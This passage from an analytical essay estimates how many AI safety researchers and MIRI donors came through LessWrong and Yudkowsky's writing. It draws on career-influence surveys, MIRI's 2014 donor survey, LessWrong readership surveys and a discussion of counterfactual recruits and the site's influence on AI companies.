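The period the survey covers is another limit. The median respondent first came across effective altruism or related ideas in 2015, at the age of 20, and Rose thought most of the recorded influence dated from 2015 to 2018. LessWrong was at its quietest for much of that period. People who arrived in 2009 or 2010 were less likely to be in the sample, because the organisers wanted recent entrants.

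A second survey followed in 2023, and Asya, in *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, published some of its results in 2026. Asya works at Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called. The 329 respondents included staff of AI companies and safety organisations, along with promising people early in their careers. They listed their four main career influences without prompting:

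| Influence | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours, a careers adviser | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| LessWrong | 12 | 4% |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Scott Alexander's writing | 9 | 3% |

Some people may have named both Yudkowsky and LessWrong. Together the two influenced 37 people if all twelve who named the site also named him, and 49 if none did. Their combined share is between 11% and 15%, larger than that of any other author in the published results but well below that of the university groups. These percentages describe people whom the grant-maker knew and admired, not AI safety researchers in general. The grant-maker also funded many of the programmes near the top of the list.

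Asya's article illustrates the newer routes with eight short career histories. Most of these people came through a student group, a book, a friend or a careers website, and then met future colleagues at a workshop. LessWrong appears in only one history, that of Ryan, who now co-leads the training programme MATS. He read LessWrong and the Harry Potter story in high school, but did not expect AGI soon until he met the idea again through effective altruism around 2020. He helped run a university group during his physics PhD, took an introductory course, failed to get into two research organisations and joined the pilot of MATS. He then sent its organisers a document on how to improve it, and they invited him to help run it.

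Ryan would count for LessWrong in a survey of how people first encountered AI risk, and for effective altruism in a survey of what changed their plans. Both results would be correct, since he could not do much about AI risk as a teenager, but the reading may have made him more receptive ten years later.

Lightcone Infrastructure quotes a much higher estimate for one recent year from John Wentworth, an alignment researcher. He would not be surprised if most people who entered the field between April 2022 and April 2023 did so mainly because of a single post by Yudkowsky, *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*, which was extremely pessimistic about humanity's chances. Wentworth based this on occasional conversations with newcomers, and people who talk to a prominent LessWrong author are more likely than others to have read LessWrong. The 2023 survey does not settle the question,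 because many of its respondents had entered the field earlier, but nothing in it suggests that one post could have had such a large effect.

LessWrong also changed what existing researchers worked on. Evan Hubinger, now at the AI company Anthropic, said that a 2018 explanation of Christiano's research was a major reason he eventually worked on it. The site helped direct his work, but he shouldn't be counted as a new recruit on that evidence.

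### Donors

Evidence about donors is older and more direct. In early 2014 MIRI asked nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 during the previous fundraising year how they had first come across it. Muehlhauser, who wrote up the results, received about 35 replies. Twenty-one people named Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias or LessWrong, and four named *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*:

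$$\frac{21}{35} = 60\% \qquad \frac{4}{35} \approx 11\%$$

Yudkowsky's writing for the public therefore accounts for about 71% of the first contacts. The remaining ten or so donors came by other routes.

The 60% figure covers both Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, and a more careful question would not have separated them easily. Yudkowsky's old posts had moved to LessWrong, so a donor who read a 2007 essay in 2012 would probably remember it as a LessWrong post. Someone who read the same essay when it was new would have come through Overcoming Bias, even if they later spent years on LessWrong. The 60% therefore applies to the whole writing project that began in 2006, and is an upper limit for the site that opened in 2009.

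How donors first heard of MIRI is also different from why they gave. Suppose a programmer reads one of Yudkowsky's essays in 2008 and forgets about it, then hears a friend argue for AI safety in 2012 and gives $5,000. The programmer would truthfully name the blog as the first contact, although the friend did most of the persuading. Someone else who first hears of MIRI in a newspaper might give only after a year of reading LessWrong. About half of the respondents said they were excited by MIRI's new focus on technical research and its results, which had little to do with how they first heard of it.

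Donors who came from the blogs may not have given most of the money. From March 2013 to February 2014, MIRI received about $1.66 million, 53% of it from its three largest donors. The programmer Jed McCaleb gave $525,000 in the cryptocurrency XRP, Thiel gave $250,000 and Tallinn gave $100,000. Other individuals and their employers gave about $690,000. The rest was $89,000 in donated goods or services and $5,000 from smaller schemes.

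Thiel was already a donor before Overcoming Bias existed, so neither blog can have introduced him. If blog readers gave 60% of the money from the other individuals, their share was

$$0.60 \times 690{,}000 = 414{,}000$$

dollars, or a quarter of the total. The true amount could be a good deal higher if McCaleb or Tallinn also came through Yudkowsky's posts. Still, a quarter of the income would have paid for several researchers.

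MIRI also found it very hard to attract new donors who had not already spent time with ideas about rationality, effective altruism, existential risk or AGI. Five years after LessWrong opened, it therefore decided to keep using Yudkowsky's indirect approach, introducing new contacts to communities interested in those ideas before asking them for money. But MIRI had put far more effort into these communities than into any others, so its trouble elsewhere may partly reflect lack of practice.

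Some earlier donors had supported the institute for its rationality training, and they gave to the Center for Applied Rationality instead when it became independent. LessWrong probably introduced some of them to the institute too. A count of the institute's donors before 2013 would include them, but it's doubtful whether they were paying for AI risk work.

### One donor's story

MIRI's *Donor Story #1* is an anonymous account by someone who gave during the 2013 summer matching drive. The donor said the decision to give depended heavily on MIRI's connection with LessWrong. They looked at MIRI's blog and papers and checked some facts, but mainly as a precaution, since discussions on LessWrong had already convinced them.

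The donor came to believe that Friendly AI was more urgent than the problems that had previously concerned them, and then looked for an organisation to support. A major reason they trusted MIRI was a famous critique of it by Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky had proposed "tool AI", software that would offer people information instead of acting on its own. The donor thought this and several of his other objections were plainly mistaken, and then found that Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser had rejected them for similar reasons. After seeing many such exchanges, the donor concluded that MIRI's staff were among the few people who understood the problem.

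The donor knew how arrogant this sounded. They had learned about the issue from Yudkowsky and were dismissing intelligent critics rather quickly, so they spent four months thinking it over. They came to respect the opposing views more but did not change their mind. Even then, they put off donating until the matching drive gave them a reason to act.

This is very close to what Yudkowsky had hoped for in 2009. A reader learned to follow the argument, changed priorities, thought for months and then donated. But MIRI published the story while trying to learn what it was "doing so right", so it can't be taken as typical. The story is also worrying, because a reader who takes a critic's objections as a sign that outsiders don't understand, and so trusts the organisation more, may never count further criticism against it. The four months of checking partly guarded against this.

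### Readers and wider sympathy

LessWrong's readers also answered surveys about themselves. Scott Alexander ran the first in 2009. A comment on *This LessWrong Survey had the lowest turnout since Scott’s original survey in 2009* lists the number of respondents each time:

| Results reported | Respondents |
|---|---|
| May 2009 | 166 |
| December 2011 | 1,090 |
| December 2012 | 1,195 |
| January 2014 | 1,636 |
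| January 2015 | 1,503 |
| May 2016 | 3,083 |
| Next survey | about 300 |

These numbers are a poor measure of readership. Survey turnout doubled in 2016, when the site was nearly deserted, and then fell by about 90%. Turnout must have depended heavily on how widely the organisers advertised the survey.

Even a good sample included many people who hardly took part. According to *2011 Survey Results* (2011), 165 of the 1,090 respondents had no karma and another 406 skipped the karma question, leaving 519 who had definitely posted or commented. Men made up 89% of the sample. Turnover was also high. Over half of the 2012 respondents had not taken the previous survey, although many of them had been reading the site at the time.

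The surveys included questions about threats to human survival and when readers expected the Singularity. The median answer for the Singularity was 2067 in 2009 and 2080 in 2011. In 2011, a quarter of the answers were 2050 or earlier and a quarter were 2150 or later. Some users suspected that an earlier question about disasters before 2100 had influenced the dates people gave, so Alexander changed the order of the questions after 104 responses, but this made no significant difference.

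So the typical respondent expected the Singularity at some point, but not for more than fifty years. That agrees with part of the institute's view, but it does not mean that the person thought the Singularity was dangerous or that the institute could do anything about it. The small change from 2067 to 2080 does not show that LessWrong made its readers less convinced, since most of the 2011 respondents were new. The 2009 figure is also hard to attribute to LessWrong, because many of the 166 respondents had presumably followed Yudkowsky from Overcoming Bias and may have formed their opinions there.

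Karnofsky is a better-documented example of a sympathetic reader. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), he said he knew about the issue only from LessWrong, Overcoming Bias and conversations with Vassar. He believed AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and thought it a shame that many people laughed at the subject. He also valued a community that thought analytically about how to do the most good. But he did not think the institute was a strong choice for donors.

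The discussion beneath his post shows where he stopped agreeing. He accepted that reducing the odds of a planet-wide catastrophe by 1% would be worth a large investment. His objection was that the arguments for particular charities sounded equally good whatever the facts about their staff and plans, and that he could not put any minimum on the institute's chance of success. Nick Beckstead, then a philosophy student, compared the situation to voting. A voter in an American swing state may have one chance in 10 million of deciding an election, and most people don't consider voting irrational. An effort with the same chance of reducing the risk to humanity by one percentage point would reduce it on average by

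$$\frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000} \times 0.01 = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$$

Beckstead thought a lifetime of effective donations could plausibly achieve that much. Karnofsky replied that he would gladly pay to avert a known one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths. He had difficulty with probabilities that nobody could estimate. In January 2012 he said he still held the views in his original post.

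The blogs had therefore convinced him about the problem but not about the institute. He later helped to found Open Philanthropy, which became one of MIRI's largest donors and a major funder of AI safety. A survey of donors in 2010 would have missed him, though he probably mattered more in the end than most of the people it would have found. LessWrong does not deserve all the credit for this, since he had years of other conversations and reading in between.

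The institute also had a few sympathisers in universities. In the 2011 questions to Muehlhauser, one user claimed that essentially no academics believed the institute did high-quality research. James Miller, an economist at Smith College, replied that he did, and that he ended his game theory classes with material from the Sequences. Another reply mentioned the philosopher David Chalmers, who admired the work on decision theory but was frustrated that the institute had not done more to present it to academics. Such academics were a minority, according to the same reply.

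### Who would have come anyway?

Every figure so far counts people who came through the site, but some of them would have come without it. Others might have joined if the site had not put them off. If *N* people arrived through LessWrong, a fraction *a* of them would have arrived anyway, and the site drove away *L* people who would otherwise have joined, then its net contribution was

$$N(1-a) - L$$

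For the 2013 donors, *N* is at most 21. If a third of them would have found and supported MIRI by another route, the site and the earlier blog brought it at most 14 additional donors, minus *L*, the number they drove away. The one-third figure is a guess, and nobody has measured *L*.

There are some clues about *a*. The institute's website had attracted Fox and a few others before LessWrong opened. In Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey, 13 of the 217 respondents had independently discovered two related communities, such as LessWrong and GiveWell, before realising that they were connected. The true number was probably higher, because Open Philanthropy didn't ask about this directly. Such people might have reached the same work by their second route.

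But the second route was often missing in the early years. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which introduced several researchers to the subject, came out in 2014, and university AI safety groups and training programmes such as MATS came later still. A mathematician who found the Sequences in 2010 had few other ways to learn that anyone was working on the problem, whereas a student today might find a group, a course or a newspaper article within a week. LessWrong therefore probably made more difference to each early recruit than to each recent one, although far more people visit it now. Surveys of effective altruists show the same change, with LessWrong more important for people who joined early and 80,000 Hours for those who joined later.

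But LessWrong influenced those newer routes too. Karnofsky and Ryan had both read it, and its ideas shaped much of what newcomers to AI safety study. Without LessWrong, some of the programmes that now seem able to replace it might not exist, or might have started later. The site may therefore have indirectly helped recruit people who never visited it, such as someone who joined through a university group in 2022.

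### Who was put off?

Rose acknowledged that the 2020 survey mainly collected success stories. People who dislike a community usually leave it and so do not fill in its surveys. Even so, respondents were more often negative about organisations and writings associated with the rationalist community than about others. Some of these influences still had a large positive effect overall, and a few had very good ratings. If people who stayed in the field complained about the rationalists more often than about anyone else, others probably left because of them.

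Academic researchers had particular reasons for suspicion. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, said in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that the field could seem like someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". She was speaking of AI safety in general, but the comparison fits LessWrong, whose founder had looked to churches for ideas on building a community. Some of the academics who found this off-putting had the technical skills the institute lacked.

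Their reluctance seems to matter less now. Saphra called safety a very popular topic in universities, and applications to MATS have increased about twentyfold in three years. Newcomers can avoid the rationalist community almost entirely.

LessWrong also led people to work on other causes, an outcome Yudkowsky had always accepted. It counts as a failure only if the site's purpose was to recruit for AI alone. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many people this involved, or how many of them would have chosen those causes without reading the site.

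### Recruits to the firms that build AI

Some people who took AGI seriously decided to build it. On 3 February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". In the text reprinted by the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023), Altman said that Yudkowsky had interested many of them in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding, and been "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Altman had some reason to tease Yudkowsky, who was loudly criticising companies like his, but other sources support the claim about DeepMind. Hagey (2025) wrote in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* that Yudkowsky inspired one of DeepMind's founders and helped connect the company with Thiel. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* also credits him with helping to introduce the founders to their first funder.

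All of this concerns Yudkowsky personally, and he had known Thiel for years before LessWrong opened, so the site may have had nothing to do with DeepMind's funding. The best evidence of its later influence on the companies comes from its operators. In a 2024 appeal for donations, Lightcone Infrastructure claimed that ideas from LessWrong had clearly and heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies, and presented this as a sign of the site's importance.

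Whether these people count among LessWrong's recruits to AI risk work depends on what they do. Someone on an AI company's safety team may be doing AI risk work, and the 2020 and 2023 surveys counted many of the companies' employees as doing so. OpenAI appeared in the 2020 results as a positive influence, mainly because its own staff rated it highly and the organisers gave the staff's answers extra weight. A critic who thinks working for such a company makes catastrophe more likely would subtract some of the same people from the total. For example, an employee who came through LessWrong to make AI safer could help the company attract customers and money for more powerful models.

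Lightcone says in its own fundraising appeal that the harm done by its wider community is probably of "comparable magnitude to the positive effects, with unclear overall sign". A high count of recruits would therefore not by itself show that LessWrong had reduced the danger from AI.

### Was LessWrong mainly a source of donors?

The evidence up to early 2014 suggests that LessWrong produced more donors than researchers. The two blogs introduced 21 of MIRI's larger donors, while LessWrong had supplied perhaps two full-time researchers on Friendly AI. But any cause has more donors than specialist staff, and people can donate without waiting for a vacancy. MIRI had also only just begun to build a research team. Counting full-time researchers can also miss people like the decision theory associates, who contributed research without joining the staff.

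The view fits the later period less well. In 2023 at least 37 people working on catastrophic risks, or likely to, named Yudkowsky's writing as a main influence on their careers. That is more than the total number of donors, from all sources, who answered MIRI's questions in 2014. Many of the 37 were probably teenagers or students when LessWrong opened. A programmer with a good salary could read the Sequences and donate the same year, but a high-school reader needed most of a decade to become a researcher, so donors were bound to appear before researchers in a count made in 2011 or 2014.
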